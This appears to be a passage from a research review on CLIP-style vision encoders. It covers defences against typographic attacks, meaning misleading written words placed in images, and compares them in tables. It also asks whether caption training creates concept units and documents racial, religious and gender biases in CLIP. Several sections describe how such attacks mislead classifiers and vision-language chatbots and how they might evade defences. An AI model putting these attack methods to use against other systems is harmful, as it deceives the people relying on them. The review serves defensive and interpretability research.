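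The relationship had the expected direction in all 29 late layers that Liu and colleagues examined across five models. Layers within one model are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 29 separate results.

By the same reasoning, the Clarity Score should fail when many images contain the same few words, because CLIP will place images with the same word together and text features will look clear. The researchers tested this by adding words from a set of five to the images. In ViT-H, the correlation between a head's score and the measured benefit of ablating it fell from 0.28 to zero. When they measured similarity with DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the correlation was again 0.28.

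The heads respond to the look of writing whether or not it forms words, so the name "text-reading head" also implies more understanding than they need. Ranking the heads with scrambled letters gave almost the same order as ranking them with real words in the base-size model (correlation 0.98) and a similar order in ViT-H (0.79). In the base-size model, even a blank border identified useful heads about as well as text did, so some of the heads selected in that model may respond to borders in general. Single features are more selective than whole heads. For 69% of the text features in the base-size model's last layer, at least half of the ten images that activated the feature most strongly contained the same word.

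### Comparing the defences

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Dyslexify and with an older defence that leaves the image encoder unchanged. The older defence, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), trains a token that goes before the category name in each label. One term in the loss trains the token to produce correct answers on images with misleading text, and a second keeps the category names close to their original meanings. The token can move the embedding of "dog" towards pictures of dogs and away from the written word.

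The table averages object accuracy over the five OpenCLIP models. For the last column, an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other kinds of writing to photographs.

| Defence (% correct) | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT photographs | Generated signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
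| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Liu, Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Liu, text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

Heads chosen by text attribution do best on RTA-100, but their advantage over Dyslexify depends on how much data Dyslexify uses. When Dyslexify chose heads using a larger set of images, Hufe and colleagues reported 68.5% on RTA-100 and 72.2% on the PAINT photographs, slightly better than Liu's method on PAINT. PAINT has only 110 photographs, so differences of one or two points there mean little.

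The result depends on which late heads are ablated. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of the same size as the Clarity Score selection. Ablating these sets changed accuracy on the generated signs by −5 to +8 points on average, depending on the model, while ablating the selected heads raised it by 13 to 23 points. Ablating the random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4 to 12 points.

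The defence can work without the dictionaries. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team, used random directions in each head's output instead of learned features and averaged their text attribution. This version scored 71.7% on RTA-100 and took less than a minute of computing per model. Averaging over many directions seems enough to tell whether a head as a whole carries text. The dictionaries are more useful for showing what the heads encode and for the Clarity Score, which became much less accurate when all heads shared a single dictionary.

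A few heads can have a large effect. In ViT-H, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3% by changing 15 heads. Changing only four heads achieved more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 66.5%.

### Switching heads off only when needed

Permanent ablation also affects images that contain no misleading text. On the largest model, the heads chosen by the Clarity Score cost 2.9 points on ordinary photographs. (Heads chosen by text attribution cost less than one point.) Liu and colleagues therefore tried switching off a head only when its output is unusually strong. They measured the length $\varphi_h$ of the vector that each selected head adds to the class token, and found its mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ over images without text. The rule is to switch off the head when

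$$\frac{\varphi_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h} > \theta$$

If a head's mean is 2.0, its standard deviation is 0.5 and θ is 1, the head is switched off only when its output exceeds 2.5. The researchers chose θ separately for each model, using some of the generated signs.

This cut the largest model's loss on ordinary photographs from 2.9 points to 0.4, but also weakened the defence. Average accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7% for heads chosen by the Clarity Score, and from 70.8% to 69.4% for those chosen by text attribution. A head that responds only weakly to the text can stay switched on.

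### Other places to intervene

PAINT changes the weights of the whole model. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images with synthetic misleading text, then took a weighted average of the old and new weights:

$$w = (1-\lambda)\,w_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,w_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Values in between can keep much of the improvement while losing less general ability. For a large CLIP model, accuracy on real attacked photographs rose by 41 points, even though the fine-tuning had not included their categories. Larger models were more vulnerable before fine-tuning but also improved more.

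In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off sparse features instead of heads. From a dictionary of 49,152 features for the last layer of a base-size CLIP, they selected those that were more active when text was added to an image. Including other features with similar directions brought the total to 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting these to zero raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 66% to 72%, compared with 73% for Defense-Prefix, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

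The two methods can be combined because one changes the image encoder and the other changes the labels. On Materzyńska's photographs, Defense-Prefix alone reached 83%, the sparse features 79%, and the combination 88%. On RTA-100, the combination was no better than Defense-Prefix alone.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues erased the text using outlier patches, which have unusually long vectors. This can work because such patches lose their local content. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer, which the researchers call register neurons, seemed to cause the outliers to form. Copying a register neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch, and setting its activation to zero everywhere else, moves the outlier to that patch.

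Jiang and colleagues located the text with text-recognition software and moved the outliers onto it. The attack then succeeded on 7.5% of RTA-100 images, down from 50.5%. Painting over the text with the region's average colour reduced the rate almost as much, to 7.6%. Both methods have to find the text first, so painting over it is the simpler practical defence. But the experiment shows that changing about 0.02% of the neurons can remove a word from the encoder's calculations.

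Hiding the text is a strong baseline for the other defences too. Hufe and colleagues used text-recognition software to find words in ImageNet-100 photographs and blurred them. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 76.8%, compared with 72.4% for Dyslexify, and accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring requires an extra step for every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation after the heads have been chosen. If an application can accommodate that step, blurring may be a better choice than modifying the encoder.

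### Models that answer in words

Blocking the route to the class token is not enough for chatbots that, like LLaVA, also receive the vectors of the patches that contain the writing. Liu and colleagues adapted their method by setting the selected heads' output to zero at every position. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text, at three levels of difficulty. These are the results for the easiest level:

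| Model (% correct) | No misleading text | Misleading text | Misleading text, heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 94.6 | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 94.9 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 95.3 | 63.6 | 63.7 |

The text lowered Gemma's score by about 45 points, and ablating the selected heads recovered only two. On the easy and medium questions, ablating a random set of heads worked about as well for Gemma. Heads that strongly affect CLIP's class token may therefore have little to do with how text misleads a chatbot.

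Defense-Prefix doesn't suit chatbots either, because it needs a list of category names, and a user without access to a model's internals can't apply PAINT or Dyslexify. Lu and colleagues designed QuISE to work without this access. It finds text in the image that bears on the user's question and makes two edited copies of the image, replacing the text with words irrelevant to both the question and the picture. The model answers the question for each copy, and QuISE changes the original answer only if the two new answers agree. The method uses Lu and colleagues' finding that irrelevant words do little harm, but the model must process more than one image per question.

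### What a model loses when it cannot read

Ablation appears to do little harm in tests on ordinary photographs, largely because those tests don't require much reading. A model can identify a dog or a plate of food without reading, but it may depend entirely on a label to tell two medicine bottles apart or on a sign to find a particular shop.

Hufe and colleagues measured this loss on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped images of words. The model had to choose the right word from a short list.

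| OpenCLIP model (% correct) | Original | Heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| Large | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| H | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| G | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| bigG | 74.8 | 54.5 |

The two smallest models lost about half of their ability to read, while the others still recognised more than half of the words. Text evidently also passes through parts of the models other than the heads that Dyslexify removes. Hufe and colleagues recommend their modified models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

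Adaptive switching protects images without text, but it can't distinguish a useful sign from a misleading one, because both can make a text-reading head respond strongly. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their method reduces the model's ability to read text.

Another option is to let the user decide for each task. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture, which determines whether it encodes the object or the printed word. Telling it to ignore text makes it more resistant to misleading labels, and it can still read when a task requires it. This works only if someone knows in advance whether the text matters, and that can vary within a single scene. For example, a robot looking for a jar marked "sugar" needs to read the jar's label but ignore the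 sticker next to it.

### Do the defences stop new attacks?

Defences can also help against some attacks they were not built on. PAINT was trained on synthetic text and helped with real notes. Dyslexify chose its heads using three printed fonts, and ablating them also reduced the effect of sticky notes. Liu and colleagues chose theirs using text in the margins, and the defence worked on neon signs and engraved plates. Scrambled letters pick out nearly the same heads as words, so changing the wording is unlikely to get around the ablation.

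However, a defence's gains can vary between datasets. In Hufe and colleagues' test on the large model, Defense-Prefix gained 32 points on Materzyńska's photographs but only 8 on RTA-100, while Dyslexify gained 10 and 17 respectively. Because the ranking of defences can change between datasets, a single benchmark is a poor guide to how well a defence will work elsewhere.

None of these tests used attacks designed to defeat the defence. Hufe and colleagues say such a test was not feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text. But an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, much as Goh and colleagues did with short category names. Attackers could also look for images that make the selected heads attend more to the text, a risk Hufe and colleagues acknowledge for models without the defence.

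Liu and colleagues say that heavily distorted, handwritten or very faint text might get around their method, although their test sets include words on sticky notes. Faint text might also keep a head's output below the threshold for adaptive switching.

Even the known attacks still work some of the time. With the random-direction version of Liu and colleagues' defense, the five models answered with the written word for an average of 17% of RTA-100 images, down from 38%. Someone who can try several stickers on the same object has a higher chance of success.

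## Does language supervision create these units?

CLIP's text-reading heads and its neurons for people and places formed during training. That training differs from the original DINO's in at least three ways that could explain them. CLIP learns from captions, which encourage it to represent a photograph of a spider and a drawing of Spider-Man similarly. Many of its training images contain writing. It also trained on far more images. Liu and colleagues, in *Data or Language Supervision*, put the totals at 12.8 billion for CLIP and 384 million for DINO, counting repeats.

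To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Train with captions or on images alone | Images, network design, amount of training |
| Writing in images | Share of training images that contain text | Training method, network design, amount of training |
| Scale | Number of parameters or training images | Training method, kind of image |

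The causes may also depend on each other. The word PIZZA on a shop sign helps CLIP find the right caption only if the caption mentions pizza, so text in images might matter a lot in training with captions and little in training without them. A full test would require training encoders on every combination of these causes and looking for concept units in each. No one seems to have done this. Several studies cover parts of it, but most measure what the encoders can do and don't look at individual units.

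### Captions that repeat the writing

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, a web collection used to train OpenCLIP models. They found writing in 54.6% of the images. In 33.4%, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the picture. (The paper's introduction says that over 90% of captions share a word with the image, which conflicts with its own counts.)

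For each pair, they measured the share of the caption's words *C* that also appear among the words *T* in the image:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

If the caption is "vintage Paris travel poster" and the poster says "Paris" and "travel", the overlap is 2/4, or 50%. The average overlap across the collection was 15%, or 30% when the researchers allowed for small spelling errors by the software.

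This is partly because the collection's creators kept only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28. CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that contain their captions' words. When Lin and colleagues erased the writing from images, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas of the same shapes in random places lowered it only to 0.326. CC12M, which was not filtered with CLIP, has writing in 37% of its images and an average overlap of 6%. The two collections differ in other ways too, but these results support the suspicion, raised by Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, that filtering with CLIP selects data from which the next model learns to read.

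Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on different selections of 3 million pairs. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Training pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4 |
| No writing in the image | 22.8 |
| Writing in every image | 7.1 |
| Writing in every image, but no caption word repeats it | 19.3 |
| At least 30% of caption words appear in the image | 3.1 |
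| All caption words appear in the image | 1.2 |

Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. When they did, the model could match many pairs by reading the text, so it needed to learn less about objects. However, selecting pairs with shared words also favors posters, book covers and slides over photographs of animals, so some of the drop may come from a shortage of photographs like ImageNet's.

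The models trained only on images with writing were the best at matching rendered words with text. Increasing the overlap between the captions and the writing in the images did not improve matching further, possibly because captions that consist entirely of words in the image tend to be short. In a similar experiment with BLIP, another vision-language model, training on images with writing instead of a random selection raised accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 71.1% to 68.9%.

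Lin and colleagues also trained a CLIP on 107 million pairs after removing every image in which the software detected text. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for an OpenAI model trained on almost four times as many pairs. The average similarity between an image of a word and the same word as text was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's model and 0.37 for OpenCLIP. Similarities are not strictly comparable between models, but the difference is large. Captions alone therefore teach an encoder a good deal about objects but little about reading. The researchers did not look for concept neurons in this model. Doing so would be useful, because a Spider-Man neuron could form there from pictures and captions but would have had almost no chance to learn the printed word.

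### The same images with and without captions

The CLIP and DINO that Liu and colleagues trained on the same 10 million images also had the same base-size transformer and the same number of passes through the data, so the comparison isolates the effect of captions. Linear probes on birds and flowers add to the results already given for ImageNet and cars:

| Test (% correct) | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
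| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The tie on ImageNet means that an encoder doesn't need captions to recognise common objects. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions, but the flowers are an exception. An encoder can only learn distinctions from captions if people write them down, and one possible reason for the exception is that people who post pictures name a car's model more often than a flower's species.

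The researchers also looked for pairs of images whose similarity was above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that were similar in CLIP tended to share a kind of object or written text, even when they looked different. Those that were similar in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. This is close to the difference one would expect if captions encourage abstract units, although the comparison used whole embeddings rather than individual units.

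They then used each encoder in LLaVA. On two tests that require reading text in pictures, the version with CLIP averaged 47.5% and the version with DINO 40.0%. On documents and charts, which also require reading, the two versions scored almost the same, 33.2% and 33.1%. The encoders received images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is too small for much of the text on a page to be legible, so the similar scores may mean only that neither version could read the documents.

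The exact form of language supervision made little difference. Across 20 sets of questions, LLaVA averaged 41.4% with the ordinary CLIP and 40.8% when Liu and colleagues used SigLIP's loss. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with a stronger one, a large pretrained language model, did not improve the image encoder either, and LLaVA averaged 40.5%.

The main limitation is the small scale of training. Twenty passes through 10 million images make 200 million training samples, which is about when Park and colleagues saw CLIP models begin to recognize text. With longer training, captions might have given CLIP a larger lead in text recognition, or DINO might have caught up.

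### Scaling up without captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with much larger models. They trained DINO and CLIP encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images, giving the captions only to CLIP. They connected each encoder to the language model Llama 3 and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions about images.

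CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while DINO's continued to rise. At 5 billion parameters and above, DINO had the higher average. CLIP was still ahead on questions about text and charts, but a DINO with 7 billion parameters closed that gap after training on 8 billion samples instead of 2 billion. Reading was the only ability that kept improving throughout this longer training.

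When Fan and colleagues trained DINO encoders with 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters on ImageNet instead of web images, the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of single objects, while web images often include signs, labels and diagrams. The researchers suspected that the larger encoders trained on web images were learning to use this writing.

To test this, they trained the 2-billion-parameter DINO encoders that Karki and colleagues later probed, using the mild and strict filters for images with text. Every encoder trained on 2 billion samples, so training with the strict filter repeated the same charts, tables and documents about 77 times.

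| Encoder and training images (% correct) | Charts (ChartQA) | Documents (DocVQA) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Mixed reading tasks (OCRBench) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 32.8 | 26.0 | 52.6 | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| DINO, all images | 23.3 | 19.0 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 26.8 |
| DINO, mild filter | 31.4 | 23.0 | 51.3 | 27.3 | 33.2 |
| DINO, strict filter | 47.5 | 32.0 | 52.8 | 29.4 | 40.4 |

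Fan and colleagues ran the experiment showing that text-rich images account for much of CLIP's advantage in reading. Karki and colleagues credit it to Liu and colleagues, whose paper contains no such test.

With the strict filter, DINO beat CLIP by an average of 4.3 points, but this lead came from charts and documents, which are the images the filter selected. The two were about equal on text in photographs, and CLIP stayed ahead on the mixed tasks. The comparison also lacked a CLIP trained on the filtered images. Lin and colleagues' results with BLIP suggest that such a model would have improved at reading too. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can learn to read without captions, but it doesn't show that captions add nothing when both kinds of encoder train on the same text-rich images.

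The tests also give the encoder help with language. Fan and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed but trained Llama 3 and a small connecting network on images paired with questions and answers. If the encoder preserves the shapes of letters, the language model can learn to turn them into words and supply their meaning. An encoder could therefore score high on these questions even if it represents the written word "horse" very differently from a picture of a horse. Karki and colleagues found roughly this in the filtered DINO encoders, which linked written words to pictures only slightly better than the unfiltered ones did.

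Fan and colleagues also measured how closely DINO's arrangement of pictures from Wikipedia agreed with the arrangement of their captions by Llama 3.1, a language model that has never processed an image. Agreement rose slightly with more parameters and more clearly with more training samples. The way things are arranged in the visible world may overlap with the way people write about them, in which case an encoder could learn some of the same structure from images alone.

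### Labels instead of captions

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, by Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), suggests that training on full sentences may not be necessary. They compared three encoders: BEIT, which learned by predicting hidden parts of images; a ResNet-50 that learned from category labels; and CLIP. They connected each encoder to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, through a single linear layer. They trained this layer to produce captions and left the encoder and the language model unchanged, so the captions could name a category only if the encoder's output already separated it from others in a simple way.

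For pictures of 50 kinds of animal, the captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with the ResNet and 13% with BEIT. The wrong answers were about equally close to the right animal for all three encoders. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, that animal shared on average 62% of its listed properties, such as stripes or claws, with the right one. BEIT's output described the general kind of animal but often did not distinguish similar species.

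The encoders also differ in design, size and training data, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that language made the difference. Merullo and colleagues therefore trained BEIT further to classify images from the same collection. On a captioning test that rewards using the same informative words as people do, its score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. On a second test, it rose from 22.3 to 51.0, below CLIP's 54.9.

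During training, a category label is just a number, so the network never processes the word "squirrel", any grammar or a description of the scene. But the labels still reflect a decision, made by people with a language, to put squirrels and rabbits in separate groups. Captions contain many such decisions, which may explain much of their effect on object categories. Category labels could not teach an encoder to read, however, and Ghiasi and colleagues found no abstract neurons for themes such as morbidity in classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, which include no such categories.

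In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) used the version with BEIT and GPT-J to find where the model converts images into words. They estimated how much each neuron in GPT-J contributed to the first noun of a caption, and which words the neuron's output made more likely. One neuron made "birds", "cages" and "species" more likely, and another did the same for "tennis", "tournaments" and "golf". They call these multimodal neurons, although the neurons are in the language model, not the image encoder.

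The linear layer could have done the translation by turning each image patch into something close to a relevant word. *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* reports a test of this, in which the researchers measured how well the words closest to the layer's output matched the meaning of human captions. For an example image of a snowboarder, the average score was 0.33, the same as for random vectors. The link to related words therefore seems to form inside GPT-J. Ablating the neurons changed the probability of the original word, so they contributed to the caption.

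These neurons show that a system can have units that connect pictures with words even if its image encoder was never trained on language. But GPT-J was trained on text and the linear layer on captions, so the neurons don't show that language is unnecessary. If a neuron in a full vision-language model responds to both a picture of a bird and the word "bird", we can't tell from that alone whether the connection comes from the image encoder.

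### Can concept units form without captions?

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a retitled version of Stevens and colleagues' paper, makes the one direct comparison of abstract units in CLIP and a self-supervised encoder, DINOv2. It re-examines the CLIP feature for crashes. In DINOv2, the researchers found features for parts of crash scenes, such as crumpled metal, but none that covered accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They attribute the difference to language supervision, since a caption may use the word "crash" for both.

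This is suggestive, but it covers only one concept in two models trained on different images. DINOv2's training set had 142 million images, selected to resemble standard collections of photographs, so it may have contained few cartoon crashes. The result may also depend on the dictionaries, because a sparse autoencoder can split one concept into several features.

Gjølbye and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that captions are not necessary, at least for the meanings of written words. They applied the tests described earlier, based on averaged directions for rendered words, to encoders trained only on images:

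| Encoder (% found among the ten nearest) | Capital city of a country | Synonym | Photographs of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 55 | 20 | 86 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 60 | 10 | 33 |
| DINOv3, size H | 60 | 6 | 65 |
| DINOv3, size L | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Fan and colleagues' DINO, 1 billion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DINOv2, size G | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two largest DINOv3 models match CLIP on capitals and group brands by industry about as well, but they are weaker on synonyms and on linking names with photographs. Writing in the test photographs does not fully explain that link. When Gjølbye and colleagues left out photographs in which software detected text, the average similarity between a name and its object in the H model fell only from 0.234 to 0.230.

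Size alone can't explain these results, because the largest DINOv2 model and the encoder from Fan and colleagues each have at least a billion parameters but show none of this structure. The H model learned by imitating the 7-billion-parameter one, so the two are not independent examples. Gjølbye and colleagues can't explain why the smaller model links names with photographs better than its teacher.

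The training images may be the decisive difference. DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where people often add words to their pictures. An encoder could learn to associate "Berlin" with "Germany" because the two words appear in the same image, or "tiger" with tigers because someone labelled a photograph. That would be a form of language supervision through pixels, without a text encoder. Training an encoder on the same images with all the writing erased would show how much of the structure depends on that writing. Gjølbye and colleagues did not run this test, and they regard the source of the structure as unresolved.

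To test what captions add afterwards, they trained ten self-supervised encoders to match photographs without detected text to written captions, or to spoken readings of the same captions. In the H model, measured with only four rendered images per word, the share of synonyms found rose from about 2% to 11% with written captions and 8% with spoken ones. The other nine encoders changed very little. The images had no writing for the new captions to connect with, so the captions probably strengthened links that the H model already had. The H model also became worse at finding capitals, so the improvement was not general.

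Captions may also help even when they aren't matched to particular images. *Better Together* (2025) trained a network on unpaired images and texts on similar subjects. For each neuron, the researchers measured the correlation between its responses to images and to text. This correlation increased during training, and in several neurons it was well above the highest value in an untrained network. Because the network still learned from text, the experiment doesn't test whether these units can form without language.

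There is therefore strong evidence that captions gave CLIP its units, but much weaker evidence that such units need captions. With captions, a base-size encoder can learn links between words and objects that have otherwise been shown so far only in very large self-supervised models or models that learned from them. Writing in the training images seems necessary for any link with printed words. It is less clear whether captions are needed for neurons like those Goh and colleagues found for people, emotions and other subjects. The tests on DINOv3 used averaged directions for words, and its links between countries and capitals don't show that it has a neuron for a country, let alone one for an emotion.

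### A comparison with the human brain

People also learn to see while they learn a language, so neuroscientists have asked whether CLIP resembles the human visual system more than other encoders do. In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three ResNet-50 encoders with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The encoders were CLIP, a model trained on category labels, and MoCo, which is self-supervised. The researchers focused on a region of the visual cortex that is important for recognising objects.

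An encoder's activations and a brain scan have no units in common, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity. For every pair of objects, they measured how different the two responses were in the encoder and how different they were in the brain, and then correlated the two lists. Because all the encoders share some structure, they also calculated partial correlations, which remove what another encoder already explains. With one other encoder, the formula is

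$$r_{AB\cdot M} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AM}\,r_{MB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AM}^2)(1-r_{MB}^2)}}$$

where *A* is the encoder of interest, *B* the brain and *M* the other encoder. Suppose the ResNet correlates 0.20 with the brain, MoCo correlates 0.15 with the brain, and the two encoders correlate 0.50 with each other (the numbers are invented). The ResNet's own contribution is then about 0.15.

In all four sets of scans, CLIP explained some brain activity that neither of the other encoders did. The scans covered 26 hearing people naming pictures aloud, 32 deaf people naming them in sign language, 33 people judging the colours of fruit and vegetables, and three people viewing thousands of photographs. CLIP's contribution was about the same in the hearing and deaf groups, so it does not seem to depend on speech. It was stronger in the left half of the brain, where most people process language, while the ResNet's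 contribution was not consistently stronger on either side.

CLIP's advantage might come from its much larger training set. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the advantage shrank when a CLIP-style model and a self-supervised one were trained on the same images. To get around this problem, they studied 33 stroke patients and measured the condition of the nerve fibres that connect the visual region with the left angular gyrus, an area involved in language. In patients whose fibres were in better condition, CLIP explained more of the visual activity (correlation 0.41) and MoCo explained less (−0.50). The corresponding fibres on the right side showed no such relationship.

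The encoders were the same for every patient, so the size of CLIP's training set can't explain why its fit varied with the state of these fibres. The result is therefore better evidence for a role of language than the comparison in healthy people. But the strokes did not damage the fibres at random, and the patients saw only 14 fruits and vegetables. With 33 people, the true correlation for CLIP could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers also tested connections to five other language areas and found no significant relationship.

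Captions shape CLIP's image encoder only during training, and afterwards it produces the same embedding whether or not the text encoder is attached. In the patients, by contrast, damage to the connection was associated with a change in how the visual cortex responded, even though they had learned language long before their strokes. Chen and colleagues suggest that language may influence vision while a person is looking at something, or that the visual cortex reorganised in the months after the stroke.

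## What social prejudices do the units carry?

CLIP was trained on captions that people posted online, and it learned some of their prejudices from the captions. In RN50x4, Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", but also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim", and to the Middle East on a map. Another neuron, for illegal immigration, responds to Latin America. OpenAI also reported a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which resembles earlier incidents where other models mislabelled photographs of people.

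A neuron can represent a religion without carrying a prejudice, but it does carry one if it also associates the religion with terrorism. That association can harm people if it changes how a system labels or ranks their pictures. The representation, the association and the harm each need separate evidence.

### Sensitive categories and stereotypes

CLIP almost certainly has units for sensitive categories. RN50x4 has neurons for age, gender and mental illness, region neurons that respond partly to ethnicity, and a neuron that responds to Pride flags and the word "LGBT". Others seem closely linked to disability, pregnancy and being a parent.

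Goh and colleagues treat such neurons as a warning sign rather than proof of prejudice, and point out that an explicit unit could even help. For example, RN50x4's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it, though they did not test this. They also suggest that studying the neurons could reveal biases that few people look for, such as different treatment of parents when a child's drawing is visible in the background.

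Some of the sums of neurons that represent emotions in CLIP include neurons for sensitive categories. The sum for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, "pressured" includes one for Asian culture, and "accepted" includes the LGBT neuron. These associations are not all hostile, and the one for "confident" may reflect posts about body image. But a person's weight is poor evidence of how they feel, and the sum can lead CLIP to use it that way.

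The neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas is harder to interpret. It may respond to dark colouring in general, or it may be polysemantic. In either case, a classifier that weighted this neuron heavily could confuse dark-skinned people with gorillas.

### The words "Terrorist" and "Muslims"

A link in one neuron could disappear when CLIP combines thousands of them, so Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's responses to rendered words. The pair mentioned earlier was "Terrorism" and "Muslim". Their raw similarity of about 0.98 came mostly from the shared background.

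Suppose that the activations for each word are a shared part *m* plus a part specific to the word. If the specific parts have length one, are at right angles to *m*, and have a cosine similarity of *c* with each other, the raw similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2 + c}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + 1}$$

For example, if $\lVert m\rVert^2$ were 23, two words with *c* = 0.52 would have a raw similarity of 0.98, and two unrelated words with *c* = 0 would still have 0.96. Averaging the activations over 10,000 English words gives an estimate of *m*, and subtracting it makes the difference between the two pairs visible.

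After this subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52. Among words that don't contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "Terrorist". The two words share few letters, so spelling probably doesn't explain the similarity. This is good evidence that CLIP's response to written words contains the stereotype, but it doesn't show that CLIP labels photographs of Muslims as terrorists.

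### Where the associations come from

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for such associations in a public collection of captioned images used to train some OpenCLIP models. They used software to find people in the images and label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million of them. They then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words.

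People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these images as in the collection overall. Black people were over-represented by 51% and men by 57%, while White and East Asian people were under-represented by 22%. The racial figures are approximate, because two human labellers agreed only moderately about perceived race. A caption about a crime may accompany a picture of a victim or a police officer rather than the perpetrator. CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between them, so these captions can still teach it to associate a group with crime.

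Girrbach and colleagues also tested how well the data predict the gender bias of a CLIP model trained on them. For 2,261 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in images captioned with the word and compared it with how much better CLIP matched the word to pictures of women than of men. A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias between words, depending on the test pictures. Researchers would have to retrain CLIP on rebalanced data to show that the captions cause the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images captioned with these words showed people who were not White.

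### Do the associations change decisions?

The clearest evidence that the units carry social prejudices concerns gender and occupation. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used a large OpenCLIP transformer to classify 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors, and 20.1% of male nurses as doctors, compared with 3.1% of female nurses. Labels differed significantly by gender in 19 occupations and by age in seven.

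Photographs of male and female doctors may also differ in clothing or setting. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used generated pictures that show both a man and a woman in each occupation, which should reduce such differences. Across 152 occupations, the average gap in accuracy between men and women was 13 to 16 percentage points for three OpenCLIP models. In each model's ten worst occupations, it was 55 to 74 points.

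Stereotypes also affect which words CLIP-style models retrieve for a face. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured whether each face was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, then averaged the pleasantness of the 500 words the model retrieved for it. Across 114 similar analyses, covering six groups defined by race and gender, bias in the embeddings and bias in the retrieved items had an average correlation of 0.83. Much of this correlation is expected because both measures use the same embeddings, but the result confirms that zero-shot retrieval does not filter out the bias.

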